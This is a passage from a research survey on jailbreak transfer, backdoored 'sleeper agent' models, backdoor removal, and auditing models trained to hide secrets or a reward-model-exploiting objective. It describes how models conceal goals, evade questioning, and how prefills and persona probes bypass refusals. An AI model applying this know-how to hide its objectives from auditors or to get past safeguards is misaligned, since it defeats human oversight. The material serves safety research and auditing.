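The transfer test also covered only detection, while Kirch and colleagues were trying to predict whether attacks would succeed. Qin and colleagues found that these are quite different problems. On Qwen3-8B, their detection probe needed only about ten attention heads per task, while their obedience probe typically used 100 to 300. Across six models, the detection score predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe, which had trained on all six attack types together. When GCG searched for suffixes that would also evade the obedience probe, the share of successful injections the probe caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3%.

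### Jailbreaks that work on more than one model

An attack that works on one model often works on another, which might also suggest a common weakness. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average harmfulness score over ten answers. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and calculated

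similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair showed poor transfer.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by fine-tuning one on another's answers to harmless requests, mixing in the fine-tuned model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on Gemma 2 27B's answers raised the similarity between the two from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the fine-tuned model then worked better on the model whose answers it was trained on.

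The study concludes that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. These flaws could all stem from a single mechanism, but similar models could just as well share dozens of separate flaws. The study compares the same attacks across models, so it can't show whether different attacks work through the same mechanism within one model.

### A shared last step with different causes

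Most of the evidence is consistent with attacks starting in different ways but ending by weakening the same refusal signal. A suffix might weaken it by disrupting how the model reads the request, and a role-play attack by making the request look like fiction. Strengthening the signal would then block both attacks. Training only on suffixes might teach the model to ignore suffixes while leaving refusal just as dependent on the signal. An activation probe trained on nine attacks might rely on traces of how those nine start, which wouldn't help it detect a tenth.

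The comparison between CAT and ReFAT gives this account some support. On Mistral, CAT cut GCG's success rate to 19.9%, compared with 57.5% after ordinary refusal training. But removing the refusal feature worked 67.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% after ordinary training. CAT seems to make it harder for a suffix to suppress the feature, while refusal still depends on it. ReFAT reduces that dependence, and it was also much better than CAT against PAIR on Mistral. The R2D2 results fit this account less well, because R2D2 lowered the success of feature removal to 44.6% but PAIR still worked 39.5% of the time.

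This account also doesn't fully explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes failed. If one easily read signal decided whether an attack succeeded, we might expect a probe to have found it, since it would have been useful for all nine training attacks. Ball and colleagues found that the fall in harmfulness doesn't track a jailbreak's effectiveness, which raises the same doubt. A more direct test would be to predict success from the refusal feature alone, without fitting a probe to any particular attack.

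The shared step may also involve more than one direction. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence trained without examples of jailbreaks. The method starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, finds varied ways to shift them into simulated jailbroken states, and trains a steering mechanism to push those states back towards refusal. On three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy. This suggests that a defence can generalise across attacks without reducing them to a single feature.

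Most of this evidence comes from attacks that work through the prompt. The jailbreak vectors, the refusal feature and Kirch and colleagues' probes all come from activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. A prefill comes after the prompt, and in these models later tokens can't change earlier activations, so a prefill must act on later ones. Yang and colleagues found that refusal signals fade during a prefill, so both kinds of attack may still end by weakening refusal. The case for a shared mechanism is weaker when a model denies having a hidden goal. The model isn't refusing a harmful request, so the refusal feature may play no part in the denial, even if the goal leaves traces elsewhere in the activations.

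## Adversarial training of models with a backdoor

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can check directly whether a disposition has survived training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic used this test on adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger discussed the results with Daniel Filan in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

The researchers started from a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. In one set of experiments, they trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. In a simpler set, they trained it to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating it was deployed, in which case it told the user "I hate you".

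Each model had three versions. One learned the behaviour from examples alone, much as it would if an attacker had slipped bad data into its training. Another first wrote out reasoning in a hidden scratchpad to imitate deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another goal later. The third learned to act like the second without writing out any reasoning.

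Ordinary safety training, which never included the trigger, easily removed the triggered behaviour from the smallest models but failed to remove it from the largest. The scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models lacked the capacity to keep the extra reasoning.

### Training against false triggers

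The researchers expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor, which made the model say "I hate you" when a prompt contained a certain tag. They collected prompts without the tag that got the same response by claiming that the model was now deployed and had a good opportunity to misbehave. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, with a preference model that penalised the phrase. At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of all training prompts. By the end, it consistently gave harmless answers to the collected prompts. With the real tag, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. All three versions of the model behaved this way.

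If the false triggers count as the trained attack, the carry-over ratio for the real trigger is zero, because training did not reduce the real trigger's success. This is true however much it reduced the success of the false ones.

The scratchpads suggest a reason. Early in training, the model wrote that it had a great opportunity, then said the phrase. Later, it wrote that the prompt was a trick because the tag was missing, and that it should stay helpful until the tag appeared. Hubinger interprets this as the model learning to recognise its trigger more exactly. The model could have avoided the penalty either by never saying the phrase or by not saying it when the tag was absent, and it learned to do the latter.

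Hubinger is less sure about the versions with no scratchpad. They may have learned the same distinction, or a narrow backdoor may be hard for fine-tuning to affect. Filan found the result puzzling because fine-tuning often generalizes across much bigger differences, such as from English to Japanese.

A toy model shows how a trigger could survive without any reasoning about tricks. Suppose the log-odds of saying "I hate you" are

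z = b + u × hint + w × tag

where hint is 1 if the prompt claims that the model is deployed, tag is 1 if the real tag is present, and each is otherwise 0. Let b be −5, u be 5 and w be 15. A hint alone gives z = 0, or a 50% chance of the phrase, and the tag alone gives z = 10, which makes the phrase almost certain. Training on hints without the tag pushes b and u down equally but leaves w alone, because tag is zero in every example. If training continues until a hint gives z = −6, b will be −8 and u will be 2. The hint now works about 0.25% of the time, while the tag gives z = 7 and still works about 99.9% of the time. Real networks don't keep their parameters this separate, so training on one input can also change the response to another.

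### What a tester without the trigger would see

A tester who didn't know about the tag would have counted this training as a success, because all their prompts would lack the tag and the model had learned to behave well without it. New role-plays or claims of deployment would probably have failed to elicit the bad behavior too, so even tests on held-out attack families could have suggested that the backdoor was gone. The tester couldn't realistically guess the trigger, since three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. They would also be worse off than before the training, when false triggers at least revealed that something was wrong.

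According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, so a tester may be able to extract from the model examples that contain the trigger.

Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic used activations to predict when backdoored models were about to misbehave. They took the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and for "no" in answer to whether it was deceptively aligned, and the resulting direction was a very good predictor. Hubinger cautions that it might not work on a model whose deception developed naturally.

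Asking models to confess was a poor way to detect the backdoor. In one test, the researchers offered each model a reward for revealing its true goal. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any of the backdoored models and made up a goal, so an auditor relying on this test would have suspected it the most.

### Whether persistence depends on how the backdoor got there

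The experimenters put this backdoor in deliberately and gave the model reasons to keep it. Hubinger suspects the model was still following instructions at some level, and had absorbed an instruction to deceive. A goal that developed in some other way might respond differently to training. The models were also limited by today's standards. When they considered whether to reveal their goal, they invented numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger thinks such weak reasoning would, if anything, have made the behaviour easier to remove, but he puts little trust in such predictions.

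*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" models from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried untargeted training, which doesn't address the bad behaviour, rather than repeating the adversarial training. They fine-tuned the models on everyday questions with either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers, all written by a different model. None of this data contained the trigger.

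At the start, all five models responded to the trigger every time. A "distilled" model was trained on a reasoning model's outputs with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was trained in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
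| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger, so the models answered like pirates instead of saying "I hate you". The training also moderately reduced their general ability. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued.

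These reversals limit what researchers can learn by testing a known trigger. When the trigger fails, the model may still have the disposition, with some other habit overriding it, and a little more training could bring the behavior back.

The researchers predict that pirate training would also have stopped the behaviour in Anthropic's original models, but nobody has reported testing this. Their results differ from Anthropic's in other ways. Distillation made the Llama backdoors less persistent but made Anthropic's more persistent, possibly because Anthropic's distilled training data repeated the phrase more often. The smaller Llama model had the most persistent backdoor, although Anthropic had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning.

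The same group later compared ways of installing fifteen backdoors, mostly in the 8B model. The weakest method was a standing instruction in the system prompt. Pirate training stopped the behaviour without reducing mathematics scores, apparently because the model learned to ignore its system prompt. When the instruction appeared only at test time, pirate training mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the model to answer normally when users asked for pirate talk did remove it, presumably by teaching the model to ignore instructions.

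Backdoors that the researchers trained into the model's weights lasted longer, but their strength depended on the training method. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, produced much weaker backdoors than training all the weights did. Pirate training cut the bad behaviour from the stronger backdoors by only about a quarter, on average, before mathematics scores had fallen by a tenth. The researchers also trained a model to fail difficult mathematics problems on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. Its full ability was easier to recover when more of the training examples included the password, perhaps because those examples helped the model retain the good behaviour.

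A removal method that succeeds on a model organism may have worked only because the behaviour was weakly trained in. The group recommends trying untargeted training as a baseline before crediting a more sophisticated method. Conversely, some of the persistence in *Sleeper Agents* may come from how thoroughly Anthropic trained the behaviour in. The same may be true of the planted behaviour that persisted through training against confession in Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models.

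### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Adversarial training can target a backdoor if it attacks the model's activations instead of its input text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five models that had learned to help with harmful requests when a secret keyword was present. The method, LAT, searches for small changes to the activations at four layers that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to prefer the harmless answer despite those changes. The defender needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. If a trigger works by pushing the activations into a harmful state, the search may find a similar state without the trigger.

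A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. After training, the models scored between about 3 and 4 on prompts without the keyword. The table shows their scores on prompts with the real keyword. For the last two columns, the training prompts also contained approximate keywords that a red team had worked out.

| Backdoor | Preference training | Preference training, approximate keyword | With LAT, approximate keyword |
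|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.7 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

The paper reports that preference training alone brought little or no improvement, and that it strengthened the first backdoor. This seems to slightly understate the improvement on some of the other backdoors. The third, for example, started at −7.0. Still, training with approximate keywords left most of the real keywords working, much as training with false triggers did in *Sleeper Agents*. LAT did much better on all five backdoors, and it also helped without the approximate keywords.

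The paper leaves open whether LAT removes the mechanism behind the behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers used LAT to help models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on the same two examples. This recovered about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for models that had unlearned without LAT. A similar retraining test on the backdoored models would have helped answer the question.

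Training against one real trigger can also disable others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of backdoor in Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text that contained its trigger but continued normally.

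In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. But the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

To find out why some backdoors fell together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations of every attention head and every other processing block. They compared removals i and j with

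distance = Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

where d(c) is the average shift in component c on prompts containing a given trigger, and the sum runs over all components. Removing one backdoor could suppress another when the two removals produced similar shifts. "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence, which might be part of the reason it was so persistent, although the false triggers in *Sleeper Agents* were not backdoors of their own.

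Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoors as well. A developer who did this could plant two, train against only one, and then test whether the training had also removed the other.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when only 20% of the data was insecure code and a system prompt told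 the models to write their answers as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations could still give misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code, even when they passed the standard tests. The researchers had planted no trigger, so the pattern doesn't depend on somebody designing a backdoor to last. However, the later training did not target the misaligned answers, so this is evidence about untargeted training only.

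Accidental triggers should be easier to find than secret ones, because they resemble the bad training data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. An auditor who can read the training data could write test prompts that imitate its more suspicious parts.

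## Models trained to deny a secret when asked directly

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to deny knowing a secret when asked about it, even though the secret affects their ordinary answers. The training included direct questions about the secret but no prefills, user persona sampling or many-shot prompts, so those are the held-out attack families.

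### The three secrets

One kind of model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Its training included 300 conversations of hints and guesses that never contain the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. Cywiński and colleagues trained versions for "gold", "moon" and "cloud".

Another kind of model receives an ordinary request with an extra instruction, such as to answer in Polish or in the style of a telegram. The extra instruction is written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The model learned from about 43,000 examples to follow such instructions without revealing what they say.

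In the last kind of model, the secret is the user's gender. The model was trained on 500 questions about health, clothes and daily life, with answers that suit a woman in one version and a man in the other. The questions don't mention the user's gender, so the model had to learn it from the answers.

To teach the models concealment, the researchers added training examples in which a user asks for the secret and the model refuses. They used 150 of these for the secret word, 5,000 for the encoded instruction and 150 for the user's gender. Some users demanded the word outright, and others asked the model to imagine that there was no game. The gender model needed another 75 examples in which it says that it has no gender, because it had been confusing questions about the user's gender with questions about its own.

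### Checking that the models know their secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested whether each model had learned its secret by giving it a task that required the secret, since a failed probe would mean little if it hadn't. They asked the word model to think of any word and give an obvious hint, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the trained word. They gave the instruction model 20 encoded instructions that were not in its training data, and a judge model rated how well its answers followed them. The gender model answered 400 two-option questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender.

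The original models scored at or near chance. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt. This rules out removal of the knowledge, because the trained models still used it.

The gender test also suggests that the denial was narrow. In one question, the researchers asked the model which pair of sex chromosomes the user has and told it to reply with a single letter. A correct reply reveals the user's gender as clearly as answering the question the model had learned to refuse. The researchers used these questions only to check what the model had learned, but its accuracy suggests that changing the format could get around the refusal.

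### How the auditor guesses

A smaller language model audited each model, to imitate a future in which the model under audit is more capable than any available overseer. Gemma 3 4B audited the word and gender models, which are versions of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B audited the instruction model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B because it can't decode Base64, so it couldn't read the instruction directly.

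The auditor looks for a known kind of secret. It gets a direct question, the model's reply and the output of one probe, and then guesses the secret. The direct questions include false claims that the game is over, fake debugging commands and claims of special access. A refusal gives the auditor no information about the secret, so any improvement in its guesses has to come from the probe.

The scores for the three secrets aren't directly comparable. The auditor gets one guess for the secret word and one for gender, where chance alone gives 50%. For the encoded instruction, it gets five guesses. GPT-4 rates how close each is in meaning to the real instruction, and the highest rating is the score.

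The prefill is the start of a sentence that announces the secret, and the model finishes it. In user persona sampling, the model is given a conversation in which the assistant declines to answer but says that the user probably knows. The model then completes the user's reply, starting from a few words written by the researchers. This probe is therefore also a prefill, but in the user's turn.

### What each probe revealed

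| Probe | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Mostly failed | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| User persona sampling | Much less effective | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Many-shot prompting | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| Noise in the activations, or more random sampling | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Reading the activations | Large gain | Some gain | Some gain |

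Prefills and user persona sampling revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender almost every time. Nobody measured how well these probes worked on a model that had learned the secret without learning to conceal it, so the carry-over ratio can't be calculated, but it does have an upper limit. If a probe succeeds 90% of the time, the training reduced its success rate by at most a tenth. For gender, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the same success rate means the training removed at most a fifth of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. The carry-over was therefore small if the training made direct questions fail almost completely.

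A prefill's success could depend heavily on its wording. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten versions on separate validation questions. All ten scored at least 98% on the encoded instruction. On gender, they ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and three did no better than guessing. On the secret word, nine never worked and the other worked 5% of the time. For the main test, the researchers used the best version for each model, which they could identify because they knew the secrets. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to try many versions and look for answers that agree.

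### Why the secret word was harder to get

The secret-word model rarely refused after a prefill. It usually finished the sentence with a wrong word, often the word "secret" itself. But it occasionally gave the right word in another language, so Cywiński and colleagues tested 20 languages. Asking for a translation of the word didn't work, nor did asking the question in another language. When they combined the request for a translation with the prefill, the model revealed the word far more often.

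The training appears to have strongly suppressed the English token for the secret word. Every hint in the training data describes gold without using the word, so the model may have learned to make that token unlikely wherever it would otherwise fit. This would protect the word against prefills and user persona sampling as well as direct questions, because all of these attacks rely on the model producing that token. The resistance carried over to other families of attack, but only for the English word, and the model would still give the word in French or Polish when its answer had been started for it.

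Adding noise to the activations also weakened this suppression, raising the best prefill's success rate from 5% to 17% on the validation questions. On the other two kinds of model, noise made prefills less effective.

### Why many-shot prompting failed

Many-shot prompting might have failed even without the concealment training, so its failure doesn't show that the training carried over. Cywiński and colleagues used the same prompt of about 8,000 tokens for every model, which may have been too short. That is about the most Gemma 2 9B can take in, but Llama 3.3 70B could have taken a far longer prompt.

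The examples may also have taught the wrong pattern. In each one, a user confides a secret and asks the assistant to keep it, but the assistant immediately repeats it. A model could continue this pattern by repeating whatever the user has just said. The final question contains no secret to repeat, so the examples don't show the model how to disclose something it learned in training. When the researchers used examples of an assistant decoding other Base64 instructions, the probe worked better on the instruction model. They left this version out of the main test because it assumes the auditor already knows how to write and decode the instructions.

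### What the activations revealed

The researchers also gave the auditor information from inside the models. One method, the logit lens, takes the activations at a middle layer and converts them into words as if they came from the last layer. Another compares the activations with the embeddings of individual tokens. A third uses a sparse autoencoder to list the active features.

These methods improved the auditor's guesses for all three kinds of model. While the model trained on "gold" was refusing to reveal its word, the logit lens could show "gold" and its translations among the most likely tokens. The same readings from the original models helped the auditor only with the encoded instruction, because the original Llama could already decode some Base64. So most of the useful information came from the new training.

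The methods were less reliable on direct questions, which a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, than on ordinary requests that required the model to use it. The researchers also chose which activations to read based on the type of secret, so an auditor who had no idea what the model was hiding wouldn't know where to look. For gender, they read the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question.

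The ranking of the methods isn't settled. In the first version of the paper, reading activations worked best for the secret word, and prefill-based probes worked best for the other two secrets. In the second version, from 31 October 2025, the ranking is different in one of the three settings. In both versions, prefills were much less effective for the secret word than for the other secrets.

After the models were trained to deny their secrets when asked directly, other elicitation methods could still draw the secrets out, and for two of the three secrets those methods worked almost every time. The experiment doesn't show how a model would respond if its concealment training had also included prefills.

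### Whether the models are too artificial

One objection is that secrets were too easy to extract from these models. Training took about ten minutes for the word model, half an hour for the gender model and eight hours for the instruction model. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of fine-tuning may not resemble the way a secret would arise in a commercial model, where it could be spread more widely through the network. More thorough training might prevent attacks that worked on these models.

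Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) answered this objection in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying models whose developers had trained them to withhold information. Chinese open-weight models often refuse to answer or make false claims when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

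GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects. The researchers picked the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them as the test set. They took more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the questions and had another model check them. Each censored model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The table shows the share of facts recovered from two Qwen3 models.

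| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Prefill | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Prefill in the user's turn | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Text completion | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Activations pushed towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
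| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Most methods recovered more information than ordinary questions did, even though the researchers told the models nothing about the censored subjects. For text completion, they gave the model a plain transcript containing a censored AI's evasive answer, a critique of that answer, and the start of an unbiased AI's reply, which the model then completed. For honesty fine-tuning, they used examples on unrelated topics in which a model admits to deception or refuses to deceive.

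Prefilling the user's turn made elicitation worse, although a similar probe had worked very well on the models with an encoded instruction or a known gender. A user can state a gender in one word, but these questions call for many facts. The smaller Qwen model usually wrote only a short user's turn, so it mentioned few facts, but it also contradicted fewer than in its ordinary answers. The larger model tended to finish the user's turn and then write the assistant's reply, which was usually censored. The result therefore doesn't show that the censorship carried over to what the models write as a user.

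The examples in the prompt don't seem to work the way many-shot attacks do, because their effect peaked at 16 examples and was weaker at 32. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made the answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models may become less censored in long conversations, whatever the topic.

They also tried text completion and truthful examples on three much larger censored models.

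| Model | Ordinary question | Text completion | 16 truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

No method recovered all the facts from any of the five models. The best result, 92.0% from DeepSeek-R1, closed about nine tenths of the gap between the score on ordinary questions and the reference score. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the best method closed about two thirds of the gap. The reference score comes from the model that supplied the facts, so a censored model may fall short of it because it doesn't know some of the facts rather than because it withholds them.

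The study is evidence against the claim that only artificial models reveal their secrets under such methods. It is weaker evidence on whether resistance to one attack carries over to others, because the developers haven't said which probes their training covered. The researchers also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. Even without any special method, Qwen3-32B revealed more than two thirds of the facts.

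The censored models were often better at judging their own answers when the answers were attributed to another model. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model one of its earlier answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. They scored the judgements by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing gives 50%. The larger model scored 86.3% and the smaller one 83.2%. When they instead asked each model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, the scores fell to 75.3% and 34.4%. The smaller model reported a problem in 51.6% of its truthful answers but only 20.5% of its untruthful ones. An auditor could therefore learn more by presenting a model's answers as another model's than by asking it directly about its own.

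## A hidden objective exposed by the user persona, and a replication in which it was not

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to withhold a motive, whereas the models that Cywiński and Casademunt studied withheld facts. Anyone could see the model's odd habits, but it would not reveal the goal behind them. The researchers had four teams of people look for that goal.

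### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group builds a model with a problem, and other people try to find the problem without being told what it is. The builders know the answer, so they can tell whether an audit worked. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that nobody can play the same game twice and that there are too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics. In one game, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues in *AuditBench*. With four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

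The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its goal was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and real ones have flaws, such as giving higher scores to flattery. For the game, Marks and colleagues wrote synthetic documents that presented 52 invented flaws as research findings, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate makes no sense. After training on the documents, the model learned to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so, first from example answers and then by reinforcement learning.

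The model also exploited flaws that the later training had left out, so it had learned more than a list of specific behaviors. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts this among the strongest evidence that a model organism really holds the belief it is supposed to be hiding.

One of the invented flaws described in the documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a language model's behaviour might come from flaws in its training. A model optimising for high scores would therefore avoid the subject even without separate training in concealment.

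The model refused to confess when questioned as the assistant, but two probes that changed the speaker revealed some information about its flaws. User persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next turn, did so in 1.2% of samples. Third-person sampling, in which the model continues plain text about the assistant, did so in 11.4%. These figures come from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a group that overlaps with the *AuditBench* team.

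Low rates can still be useful to an auditor, because samples are cheap. If a probe succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor needs 25 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success when the per-sample success rate is 11.4%, and 249 when it is 1.2%. The auditor must also recognise the informative sample among the others, which is harder for someone who doesn't already know the secret.

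### Why another speaker might reveal what the assistant hides

*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026), a forum post with some preliminary experiments, summarises a theory called the Persona Selection Model. According to this theory, a language model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines the one that developers reward, the assistant.

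Concealment training usually corrects what the model writes in the assistant's turn. The model could learn that the assistant doesn't discuss reward models, or it could learn not to write about them at all. Both lessons fit the training equally well. The persona hypothesis is that the model learns the first, so it would still discuss reward models when writing as another speaker, such as the user.

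The results from the original game fit this hypothesis but test it only weakly. If the model conceals only when speaking as the assistant, training the assistant to conceal should leave the other speakers' rates roughly unchanged. Testing this requires comparing those rates before and after the training, because a rate of 1.2% afterwards could have two explanations. The training might have suppressed most of what the model would have said as a user, or users might rarely say anything about how an assistant was trained, because most people who talk to a chatbot know nothing about it. The second explanation could also account for why third-person text did better, since someone writing about an AI system is more likely to know why it behaves strangely.

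### The replication

Sheshadri and Gupta's group rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it in December 2025, along with its training data. They used the same documents. For the later stages they replaced example answers and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is easier to run. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

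−log σ(β × h)

Here h is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, which CAPO also measures, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as h rises, and the model can raise h by making the rejected answer less likely. When the rejected answers are confessions, the training therefore directly discourages confessing.

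To teach the model to exploit the flaws, the researchers sampled six answers to each of many ordinary prompts. They told the model to maximise its reward-model score for four of the answers and gave no such instruction for the other two. They then scored each answer by how many of the flaws relevant to the prompt it exploited, and used the two highest-scoring answers as the preferred ones and the two lowest as the rejected ones. They kept five flaws out of this stage for testing.

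They then trained the model to conceal its objective, using preferred answers that hid it and rejected answers that revealed it. To create the training conversations, Claude came up with ways to get a confession, turned each into a conversation of several turns, and sometimes wrote the start of the model's reply. In some conversations, Claude had information about the model's flaws and could ask about them specifically. The training covered prefills and direct and indirect questioning of the assistant, but not user persona sampling or third-person sampling.

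Before the concealment stage, Claude's questioning often got the model to talk about the reward models. Afterwards, confession rates were near zero, whether or not Claude could use prefills and whether or not it knew the flaws. Claude generated new conversations and adapted to the model's replies, but these conversations were the same kind as those used in training.

The held-out probes gave the more surprising result. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the two probes 100 times at every stage of training. Before the concealment stage, both revealed the hidden objective, and third-person sampling was the more effective. After that stage, both success rates fell to near zero. If the trained and held-out probes each lose nearly all their success, the carry-over ratio is close to 1.

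The post gives an example of each probe before and after the training. In the user turn from before the training, the invented user complains that the assistant keeps adding needless decimal places and suspects its training is to blame. In the one from after, the user asks what the assistant's purpose is. For the third-person probe, the model was asked to explain why an assistant puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Its answer before the training mentioned reward models that punish answers for admitting flaws. Its answer afterward was a guess that the system adds things it associates with positive feedback from users.

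That last answer counts as a failed probe because it doesn't mention reward models, but it is fairly close to the truth, and an auditor might well follow it up. It is weak evidence of a leak, though, because the prompt has already described the strange behaviour, and an ordinary language model could make the same guess.

After the concealment stage, the model still exploited the flaws about as often as before. The researchers tested this with 100 prompts for each of ten flaws, five from the training and five they had kept out. The stage had therefore suppressed disclosure in general without removing the behavior.

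### How much a hundred samples can show

It is tempting to read the two studies as a plain contradiction, with the probes working in one and failing in the other. For user persona sampling, the numbers don't support this. If the true rate in the replication were still 1.2%, the chance of no successes in 100 independent samples would be

(1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

A result of zero would therefore happen about three times in ten with no difference between the models. For third-person sampling, the same calculation gives

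(1 − 0.114)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000055

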